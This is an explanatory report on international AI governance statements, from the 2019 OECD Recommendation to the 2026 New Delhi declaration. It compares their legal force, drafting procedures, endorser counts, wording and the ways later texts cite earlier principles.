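# International consensus documents on AI governance and their relation to earlier principles

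## What are international statements on AI, and what force do they have?

International statements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments jointly state how they think the technology should develop and what they intend to do about it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted what it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The G20, UNESCO, the G7 and the United Nations General Assembly followed, and since November 2023 a series of AI summits has added declarations every six to twelve months. Nearly all of these texts are non-binding, meaning that states make a political commitment but take on no duty under international law. A government that later acts against such a text may face embarrassment, but no court can enforce it.

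Three terms recur throughout. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI, researches its risks or writes guidance; some have since dropped "safety" from their names. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can prevent it from doing.

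### Who issues the texts, and in what form

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 adds China, India, Brazil and other large economies. Both are informal groups without founding treaties, and their leaders issue political declarations. The AI summits work in much the same way. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024 with Britain as co-chair, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts choose the theme and name, so the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

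The OECD, a treaty-based organisation, has a fixed set of legal forms, which it explains at the end of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A Decision binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation, such as the 2019 AI text, is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects the countries that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. Individual governments, rather than an OECD organ, adopt a "substantive outcome document" at a meeting. A summit declaration is closer to an outcome document, since its authority comes only from its signatories.

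The OECD Council instructed one of its committees to report on how countries were implementing the Recommendation. The first report, in 2024, led to a revision that May, and the next report is due within five years of the revision. None of the summit declarations names a body that has to report on whether the endorsers did what they announced. Neither kind of text is enforceable, but the OECD is required to review its Recommendation again, while follow-up on a summit declaration depends on the next host's interest.

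The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can likewise only make recommendations to states on AI. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, also issued its text on the ethics of AI as a recommendation. The General Assembly adopted its March 2024 resolution by consensus, which means that no state called for a vote. A text adopted this way has no list of endorsers, and every member counts as having accepted it, including those that said nothing.

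Unlike an international statement, a treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The words "sign" and "ratify" apply to treaties, and "endorse" is the accurate word for everything else. Governments and newspapers are careless about this distinction. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that ten countries and the EU "signed" the Seoul text. Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI* (2026) called the New Delhi text both non-binding and the "First Ever AI Treaty".

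### How a text is made

The host government writes a draft and circulates it to the others, who send back comments until they can accept the text. Most of this leaves little public trace. The EU is an exception, because the European Commission, its executive, may not endorse a text for the Union on its own authority. In *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states sit, traced this rule to a July 2016 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. The court confirmed that the Council makes the policy when the Union negotiates with outsiders, even if the result is non-binding. The institutions then agreed on a procedure, and its paperwork shows how a summit statement comes about.

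The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records how the EU prepared to endorse the Paris summit's statement. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council that it meant to attend the summit and endorse the resulting statements as non-binding instruments. The Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. The Commission brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the delegations discussed them and sent written comments. The Council received a final version, revised to reflect those comments, on 4 February.

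The member states then voted in writing. According to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February, after two extensions, with all delegations in favour. Italy attached a reservation because it had seen too few details of the new platform for public-interest AI that the statement announced, and wanted to decide later whether to join.

The text changed after the EU approved it. The approved version, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still gave the number of participating countries as "XX" and included a sentence crediting the participants with work towards a "mapping" of AI governance. In the version the French president's office released on 11 February, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants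 instead took note of discussions in other forums. The EU's name is therefore on wording that differs slightly from the text its members had voted on.

The New Delhi declaration went through similar steps in less time. The Austrian Parliament's register entry *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates the first step to 15 January 2026. By 10 February delegations had a revised draft, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with a blank for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names. The second step came three days later, with the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The Austrian Parliament's entry for the *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows that the text then went to the member states' ambassadors for a vote on 18 February,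 again in writing. On 20 February the European Commission announced in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen would endorse the declaration for the EU.

The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published is the same as the draft of 10 February, apart from the blanks and some language corrections, so the negotiators had settled the wording more than a week before the leaders met. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration was widely expected on the Friday but came out late on the Saturday, with both the United States and China among the endorsers. The delay did not change the wording, so the question still open in those last hours was probably who would endorse it.

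Governments would hardly take such trouble over texts they thought worthless. Refusals to sign also suggest that the texts matter. On the last day of the Paris summit, Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that two of the most important AI powers had not signed and had not immediately explained why. Refusing makes sense only if endorsement has political consequences, perhaps at home or in the next negotiation. But those consequences cannot be severe. Iran and Israel both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Russia and Ukraine, and it is hard to imagine those four accepting the same enforceable duties on a new technology within weeks.

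### How to weigh the verbs

Nobody can enforce these texts, so much of their force depends on which verbs they use. Diplomats argue over the verbs, and the usual order of strength is fairly clear, although no official scale ranks them and drafters are not wholly consistent.

The weakest phrase is "take note of". In New Delhi governments "take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", which acknowledges that the charter exists without endorsing it. The phrase occurs six times in that declaration, mostly before initiatives also described as voluntary. To "recognise" something is to accept that it is true or that it matters. When the leaders in Seoul "recognize the importance of interoperability" between national frameworks (the ability of different rules to work together without being identical), they promise no action.

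"Intend" expresses a plan for the future, which can change without anyone breaking their word. The same leaders used it in an annex on the science of AI safety titled "Statement of Intent", where they declared, "We intend to coordinate our efforts". "Resolve" is firmer because it reports a decision. At Bletchley Park, governments wrote "we resolve to support an internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. "Commit" is the strongest. The ministers in Seoul were "committed to promoting AI education", so a government that then did nothing for AI education could be accused of bad faith.

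The strength of a statement depends on what its signatories promise to do as well as on the verb they use. The New Delhi declaration ends with a strong verb, "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", but nobody could establish that a government had failed to advance an aspiration. The ministers in Seoul used a weaker one, writing that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on identifying the levels at which risks from frontier AI would be severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. A planned product with a date is easier to check than a commitment to something vague. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the New Delhi text had no concrete commitments, which is a fair reading even though the text uses the word "committed".

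Small qualifiers can also weaken a commitment. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and "as appropriate" lets each government judge when to act. They also "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent, but that burden falls largely on companies, which did not endorse the declaration. The OECD's principles mostly use "should", where a treaty would normally use "shall".

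### The main documents and their endorsers

The table covers the summit declarations and the texts that later statements cite most often. The OECD figures are as of May 2019 and come from AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

| Date | Document | Issuing body | Endorsers | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Recommendation on AI (revised 2023 and 2024) | OECD Council | 42 countries at adoption | Recommendation |
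| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 leaders, Osaka | 19 countries and the EU | Political declaration |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO General Conference | 193 member states | Recommendation |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders | 7 countries and the EU | Political statement with a voluntary code for companies |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Declaration |
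| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems | UN General Assembly | Consensus, no list | Resolution |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with Statement of Intent | AI Seoul Summit, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI Seoul Summit, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Ministerial statement |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | No vote, no list | Annex to a resolution |
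| February 2025 | Paris Statement | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on an early list | Statement |
| August 2025 | Resolution on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | Consensus, no list | Resolution |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | AI Impact Summit | 88 at first; 92 on the longest list (90 countries and two organisations) | Declaration |

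The last two summits have no single agreed number of endorsers. For Paris, figures range from 58 to 61 countries. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries, of which 58 are countries, so counting every entry as a country gives 60. The Élysée's press version has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 countries, and it includes fifteen organisations, among them the UN, a consumer association, a French university and the AI company Hugging Face. The count also depends on the date, because the Élysée said on the day that more countries might still join, as Business Recorder reported.

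The New Delhi figures differ for similar reasons and can be almost entirely reconciled. On 21 February 2026, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gave a total of 88 countries and international organisations. Daily Sabah split that total into 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave the new total on 24 February. A list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), falls between the two counts because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

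Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted "89 countries and the EU", which is the same 91 endorsers without the agricultural fund. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs also includes Colombia, bringing the total to 92, although the Indian government magazine New India Samachar still printed 91 in March, in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Both 91 and 92 include the EU and the fund, so a headline that gives either as the number of countries is two too high.

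## Which earlier principles do they build on?

The summit declarations build on four sets of principles that governments wrote between 2019 and 2023. The OECD adopted its Recommendation in 2019, and the G20 adopted most of it within weeks. UNESCO then wrote a much longer text. In 2023 the G7 turned the OECD principles into instructions for the organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

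### The OECD Recommendation

More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work for the Recommendation. According to the OECD, they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee used their work to write a draft, which the Council adopted in May 2019. In the announcement, which AIhub republished, OECD Secretary-General Angel Gurría predicted that the principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI".

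The first half of the text contains five principles. Most of them apply to "AI actors", a term that covers everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including a company that only uses a system someone else built. In their current form the principles are:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone involved should steer AI towards results that benefit people and the planet, such as greater creativity and less inequality.
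2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them. AI actors should build in safeguards for these, such as human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability. AI actors should give people meaningful information about their systems, including what a person needs to challenge a harmful output.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without "unreasonable" risks.
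5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for how their systems function, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every phase.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments. They should invest in research and development, foster an "ecosystem" of data, computing power and shared knowledge, and shape a policy environment in which developers can test systems under controlled conditions and different countries' rules work together. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market and cooperate internationally, for instance on technical standards. The OECD attached no figures or deadlines to these recommendations.

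The Recommendation also defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, to meet "explicit or implicit objectives". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence "physical or virtual environments". Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. Inference is the most important part of the definition because it separates AI from ordinary software. A system that works out a household's heating needs from past behaviour meets the definition, but a thermostat that switches on the heating at 18 degrees probably does not, because it follows a rule that a person wrote.

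The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only its definition of an AI system. It removed the 2019 reference to "human-defined objectives", which fitted poorly with systems that acquire their goals from training data. It also added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material).

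In its May 2024 revision, the OECD added a clause on mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The 2019 text had no equivalent. Other new clauses cover disinformation that AI amplifies, deliberate misuse, and uses the developer never intended. The risks that AI actors should manage now include human rights more broadly, labour rights and intellectual property, in addition to privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The OECD also moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability.

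Many of these additions come with an exception. Mechanisms for overriding a system should exist "as appropriate", and mechanisms that protect the integrity of information should exist "where technically feasible". A developer who lacks such a mechanism can therefore argue that the circumstances did not call for one.

### The G20 AI Principles

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and put AI on the agenda, which The Japan Times (2019) described as a first for G20 talks. On 9 June, G20 ministers agreed on the principles that the OECD had adopted the month before. The annex to their statement, *G20 AI Principles* (G20, 2019), reproduces the OECD's five principles and five recommendations almost word for word, with a footnote crediting the OECD. The declaration that G20 leaders issued in Osaka later that month, since republished (G20, 2024), commits them to "a human-centered approach to AI" and welcomes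 the "non-binding G20 AI Principles".

The G20's main contribution was to bring in more states. Argentina and Brazil had already adhered to the OECD text as non-members, but China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not. The *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019), issued at the close of the ministers' meeting, records that all G20 members took part. Within three weeks, principles from a group of mostly wealthy democracies thus had the support of the largest states outside it. Guests such as Egypt, Singapore and Viet Nam also attended, but the annex records only the G20's position.

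The new supporters accepted less than the OECD's adherents had. At the start of the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles, which deal with the conduct of AI actors, but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which deal with governments' own policies. The ministers' statement likewise presents the recommendations only as "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

The G20 also left out the OECD's definitions, so its members agreed on how AI systems should behave without defining the term. They did not assign a committee to report on progress either. But they kept the phrase "democratic values", which China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted.

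### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's members asked for a text on AI ethics in November 2019 and adopted it two years later. The resulting *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs, and member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis". Its three layers are values, which state the ideals, principles, which spell them out, and policy areas, which contain the measures governments should take.

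UNESCO's four values are human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Five of its ten principles match the OECD's: safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. UNESCO makes sustainability and human oversight separate principles, while the OECD mentions them within others. The remaining three are proportionality and doing no harm, public awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance that involves many groups in society.

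UNESCO is most specific in its eleven policy areas, which are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. For example, it says governments should set aside public money for programmes that support girls and women in the digital economy. Companies from a country with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to a country without any. In health care, humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

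The OECD's principles mostly concern how to build and run AI systems well, while UNESCO asks first whether anyone should use AI for the task at all. Under UNESCO's principle of proportionality, whoever chooses an AI method should be able to show that it is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, and has rigorous scientific foundations. A public authority that wanted software to infer criminal intent from faces would have to show that the science works before addressing accuracy or bias. UNESCO applies similar reasoning to the environment, stating that "AI should not be used" where the damage would be disproportionate.

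UNESCO also drew several limits that have no counterpart in the OECD text:

- Nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly) or for mass surveillance.
- "As a rule", humans should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.
- States should not give AI systems legal personality, so responsibility always stays with a person or an organisation.
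- People should be able to tell whether they are dealing with an AI system that imitates a human, refuse the interaction and ask for a human instead.

These prohibitions are not binding, since they are worded with "should" and the whole text is voluntary. Some campaigners still welcomed them. AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, praised the passages on mass surveillance, conserving resources and the rights of people affected by AI in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. It complained that the European Commission's draft AI law at the time lacked such language.

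UNESCO's text covered more countries than any before it, because the organisation had 193 member states. The United States, which had the most advanced AI industry, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and so had no vote on the text.

### The Hiroshima Process

The OECD, the G20 and UNESCO wrote for everyone who deals with AI. The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023, was aimed more narrowly at organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including generative AI. On 30 October 2023, the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

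Both list the same eleven actions, but the code gives more detail. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and during deployment, and keep looking for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt and disclose policies for managing risk. They should protect their systems against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks. The other actions concern research on reducing risks, work on global problems such as climate and health, international technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

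The G7 described both documents as building on the OECD principles, and safety shows how values became duties. Under the OECD principle, a system should be "robust, secure and safe", but developers decide how to achieve this. Under the G7's code, developers should have their systems tested both internally and by independent outsiders, in secure environments and at several points, especially before release. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave.

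The code also lists risks that these tests should look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The OECD's text mentions none of these. The G7 also wants developers to keep model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it) in a secure environment with limited access, and to run a programme against insider threats.

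The code is not always stricter than the guiding principles. Under the guiding principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". The code lists this only as one of several things that appropriate measures "could include". However, the code adds a sentence on safeguards for copyright-protected content.

The code repeatedly uses the phrase "organizations commit to", which is odd in a text by governments because no company took part in the G7's decision. A developer is committed only once it has endorsed the code, and even then the code is "voluntary guidance". The G7 presented the documents as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and let each jurisdiction apply them in its own way. It also promised monitoring tools, and the OECD later developed a voluntary reporting framework for companies,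 as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* explains.

The two documents became part of a larger package. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a scholarly paper, lists an OECD report on generative AI and a set of joint projects among the package's other parts. The package also includes a second version of the principles, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the eleven principles to everyone in the chain "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 added a twelfth principle, that AI actors should improve their own and others' understanding of the technology and cooperate on new risks. This principle is much vaguer than the original eleven, probably because it has to apply to schools as well as software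 companies.

### Transparency in four versions

Transparency appears in all four texts, so it is a good test of how much they have in common. The table compares their central wording on transparency.

| Text | Central wording | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| G20, 2019 (the OECD's original wording) | People whom a system harms can challenge the outcome with "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" | The person affected |
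| OECD, revised 2024 | "where feasible and useful", plain information on "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" | The person affected |
| UNESCO, 2021 | People can "access the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms" | The person affected, and sometimes the public |
| G7 code, 2023 | "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" | The public, and organisations that use the model |

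Suppose a bank uses a language model developed by another company to assess loan applications, and it turns an applicant down. Under the 2019 wording, the developer and the bank are both AI actors. Between them, they should make sure the applicant knows an AI system was involved, understands the outcome and can challenge it. To challenge it, she needs plain information about the factors and logic behind the refusal, so the developer would have to give the bank enough insight into the model to provide that information.

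Explaining the logic behind a large language model's answer is hard, because even its developers often cannot say why the model produced it. The OECD's revision eases this problem by asking for such information only "where feasible and useful". The new wording is broader in other respects. The plain information is now for everyone the system affects, whether or not they were harmed, and it includes the sources of the data. The developer should also explain the model's capabilities and limits. But if nobody can work out the logic behind a refusal, the applicant has a weaker claim to that explanation than under the 2019 text.

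UNESCO would give her the most. The bank should tell her that an algorithm informed the decision, let her see the reasons, and name a member of staff who can review and correct it. The developer should "commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable". Taken literally, this would rule out using most of today's large models for such decisions. UNESCO softened it by adding that the degree of explainability should suit the context and impact, and that transparency may have to give way to privacy, safety or security. If there is a serious threat to human rights, the developer might also have to share code or datasets.

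The G7's code would give the applicant almost nothing directly, and no explanation of why the bank refused her. Under the code, the developer would publish a report with each significant release, covering safety evaluations, red-teaming results and the model's capabilities, limitations and effects on society. The bank could learn from the report that the model was unsuitable for credit decisions, which might have spared her the refusal.

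Two developers could truthfully call themselves transparent while disclosing different things. One could follow the G7's code fully without explaining any individual decision. The other could satisfy the OECD's wording on transparency if it explained each decision but published nothing about whether its model helps people build weapons.

### How much the principles have in common

Researchers had begun to compare AI principles before most of these texts existed. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched the web systematically for guidelines from governments, companies, professional bodies and other organisations. They found 84 documents, coded the content by hand and sorted it into eleven groups of principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. Transparency was the most common,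 appearing in 73.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten, Hannah Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) covers a smaller set of 36 prominent documents. It identifies 47 principles, groups them into eight themes and counts how many documents touch on each theme. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
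|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 94% |
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 100% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 60 (71%) | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 97% |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 97% |
| Freedom and autonomy, or human control | 34 (40%) | 69% |

Fjeld and colleagues found more agreement, probably in part because of their method. They reviewed prominent general statements, which tend to cover everything, while a wide search also turns up narrow documents about a single profession or problem. They also counted broad themes, which are easier to touch on than specific principles. Their 36 documents included both the OECD and the G20 principles, so they counted one text twice.

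Even so, both studies point to a common vocabulary that predates the OECD Recommendation. Jobin and colleagues finished their search in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted it, and four of their five most frequent principles (transparency, fairness, safety and accountability) correspond closely to things the OECD then asked for. The fifth, privacy, appeared in the OECD text under human-centred values. Sustainability, by contrast, occurred in only 14 of the 84 documents, yet the OECD put sustainable development into the title of its first principle and UNESCO made sustainability a separate principle. Governments evidently cared about it more than other groups that wrote AI guidelines did.

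A count of this kind shows how often a subject comes up, but little about what the writers want done. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they concern, and how to put them into practice. They also noted that richer countries had produced most of the guidelines, and that Africa and South America hardly featured except through international organisations.

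### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Critics of such principles go further, arguing that governments can agree on the words because each attaches its own meaning to them, so the agreement is worth little. For example, Canada and Saudi Arabia both supported the G20 text that tells AI actors to respect "democratic values", though they can hardly have had the same thing in mind. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) raised a similar point, reporting that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Such a government need not admit to any contradiction, because UNESCO did not define "mass surveillance" and an official can always describe a network of cameras as crime prevention.

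The texts also give little guidance on what to do when principles conflict. For example, a hospital may need more patient data to make a diagnostic system fair to a minority, but collecting it can reduce privacy. UNESCO acknowledges that its principles can conflict and calls for a "contextual assessment" that respects human rights and proportionality. That rules out some answers, but two governments could follow it conscientiously and still reach opposite conclusions. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and does not rank them either.

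The usual defence is that shared terms make later rules compatible, even if the first agreement has little substance. In its overview of the principles, the OECD writes that countries use them to build "a foundation for global interoperability", and it names the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition of an AI system. If two jurisdictions share that definition, a company can work out once which of its products the rules cover. The AI guidelines for business from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications contain a section on the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors, so a firm that follows the G7's list has less to do to follow the Japanese guidelines. The leaders at Seoul made the same connection in their declaration, published by the UK government, where one paragraph covers both interoperability and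 support for the Hiroshima code.

Vague words can also help people outside government. AlgorithmWatch cited UNESCO's text against the European Commission's draft within days of the text's adoption, which was possible because the governments had put their wishes in writing. Critics of surveillance in any member state can use the same passage, whatever their own government meant by it.

The defence works well for technical terms and for lists of what a report should contain, because two countries that disagree about politics can still use the same definition or reporting format. It works much less well for fairness or democratic values, where the disagreement is about substance and using the same word does not settle it.

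China and Russia accepted the earlier principles through the G20, which dropped the OECD's definition of AI, and through UNESCO, which chose not to give a single definition because it would have to change with the technology. The OECD's revision of its own definition two years later supports that reasoning. As a result, the states furthest apart politically share the principles but not a definition of the systems they apply to.

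## How do later statements take over earlier ones?

The G20 copied the OECD's principles when it adopted them in 2019, so the two texts can be compared directly. The summit declarations are harder to trace because they use earlier work more loosely. They restate principles without giving a source, welcome a text by name, back a process that another body runs, acknowledge a list of initiatives, or mention existing work in general terms. The form of reference affects what an endorser has accepted. A government that welcomes the OECD principles by name can be reminded of each one, whereas a government that refers to "existing initiatives" has committed itself to very little.

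### From Bletchley's list to New Delhi's general reference

The Bletchley Declaration restates earlier principles without attribution and in weaker form. In it, governments welcomed the recognition that a list of subjects "needs to be addressed": human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. Most of these terms come straight from the OECD and UNESCO, but the declaration names neither. Under the OECD text, AI actors should respect human rights, while the governments at Bletchley agreed only that the subject needs attention, without specifying from whom.

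The Bletchley Declaration also notes that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" could be relevant. The G7 had published its Hiroshima code two days earlier, so the drafters almost certainly had it in mind. The declaration does not name the code, which probably made the sentence easier to accept for China, India and others who had no part in the G7's work.

A smaller and more like-minded group endorsed the Seoul Declaration six months later: the leaders of the G7, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. They named their sources, and in paragraph 8 of the text published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they "welcome the recently updated OECD AI principles". They also welcomed the UN General Assembly's March resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). They only "acknowledge"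 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a group of countries that support the G7's process.

Unlike a copy, a reference to a text can take in later revisions, which is an advantage if they improve the text but not if they weaken it. The OECD revised its principles on 3 May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul summit, and the leaders there accepted the new version in half a sentence. The G20's copy still has the 2019 wording. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, reports criticism that the OECD's revision weakened the language on contesting adverse decisions and combating algorithmic bias. The leaders in Seoul expressed no such reservation when they welcomed the revision.

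In paragraph 3 the same leaders promised to keep "supporting the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima code, or helping to put it into practice. This kind of reference concerns future work more than existing wording. The main product, the OECD's reporting framework for companies, came out in February 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The leaders in Seoul had, in effect, supported it nine months before it existed. They included the leaders of Australia, South Korea and Singapore, which are not members of the G7, the group that owns the code.

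Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul the next day. This larger group included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and its statement returned to the Bletchley method. It lists "principles for AI safety and security", among them transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight, but does not mention the OECD, the G7 or the resolution the leaders had welcomed. The ministers may have felt that the leaders had already cited the earlier work, but it is at least as likely that a wider group found it harder to agree on whose work to cite.

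The Paris statement, released by the Élysée, acknowledges nearly everyone's earlier initiatives. Paragraph 3 begins by "acknowledging existing multilateral initiatives on AI" and lists the General Assembly's resolutions, the UN's Global Digital Compact, the UNESCO Recommendation and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, followed by the "works" of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. China thereby acknowledged the G7's Hiroshima Process, although it is not a G7 member, and European governments acknowledged an African strategy.

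The disadvantage of such a list is that it commits nobody to the contents of the initiatives. "Acknowledging" is about as weak as "taking note", and the list does not distinguish between a strategy, a voluntary recommendation and the work of bodies that also make binding rules. The participants did not attribute the priorities that follow to any of the initiatives. They went further on one point in paragraph 4, reaffirming their commitment to start the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

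The New Delhi declaration no longer names any earlier initiatives. In the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, it refers to earlier work only once, with the words "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". The Bletchley Declaration used a similar formula five times, with small variations, but it also restated the principles. The New Delhi text mentions none of the subjects on Bletchley's list, which include human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. It does name at least eight new products of the summit, including a charter, two "commons" and two playbooks.

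One New Delhi sentence resembles an earlier one from Bletchley. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters worked from the Bletchley text, they changed "risks" to "security aspects", dropped the reference to actions, and replaced "especially urgent" with "important".

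### What the four summits name

The table shows which earlier work appears by name in the main text of each summit. For Seoul this is the leaders' declaration.

| Earlier work | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Not named | Named: the updated principles | Named: the OECD's "works" | Not named |
| UNESCO | Not named | Not named | Named: the Recommendation | Not named |
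| Hiroshima Process | Not named | Named: the code and the Friends Group | Named: the process | Not named |
| UN work on AI | Not named (only the Sustainable Development Goals) | Named: the March 2024 resolution, the talks on the Compact and the advisory body | Named: the resolutions, the Compact, the panel and the dialogue | Not named |
| Council of Europe | Not named | Named only as a body | Named: its "works", but not its treaty | Not named |
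| Previous summits | Does not apply | Named: Bletchley | Named: Bletchley and Seoul | Not named |

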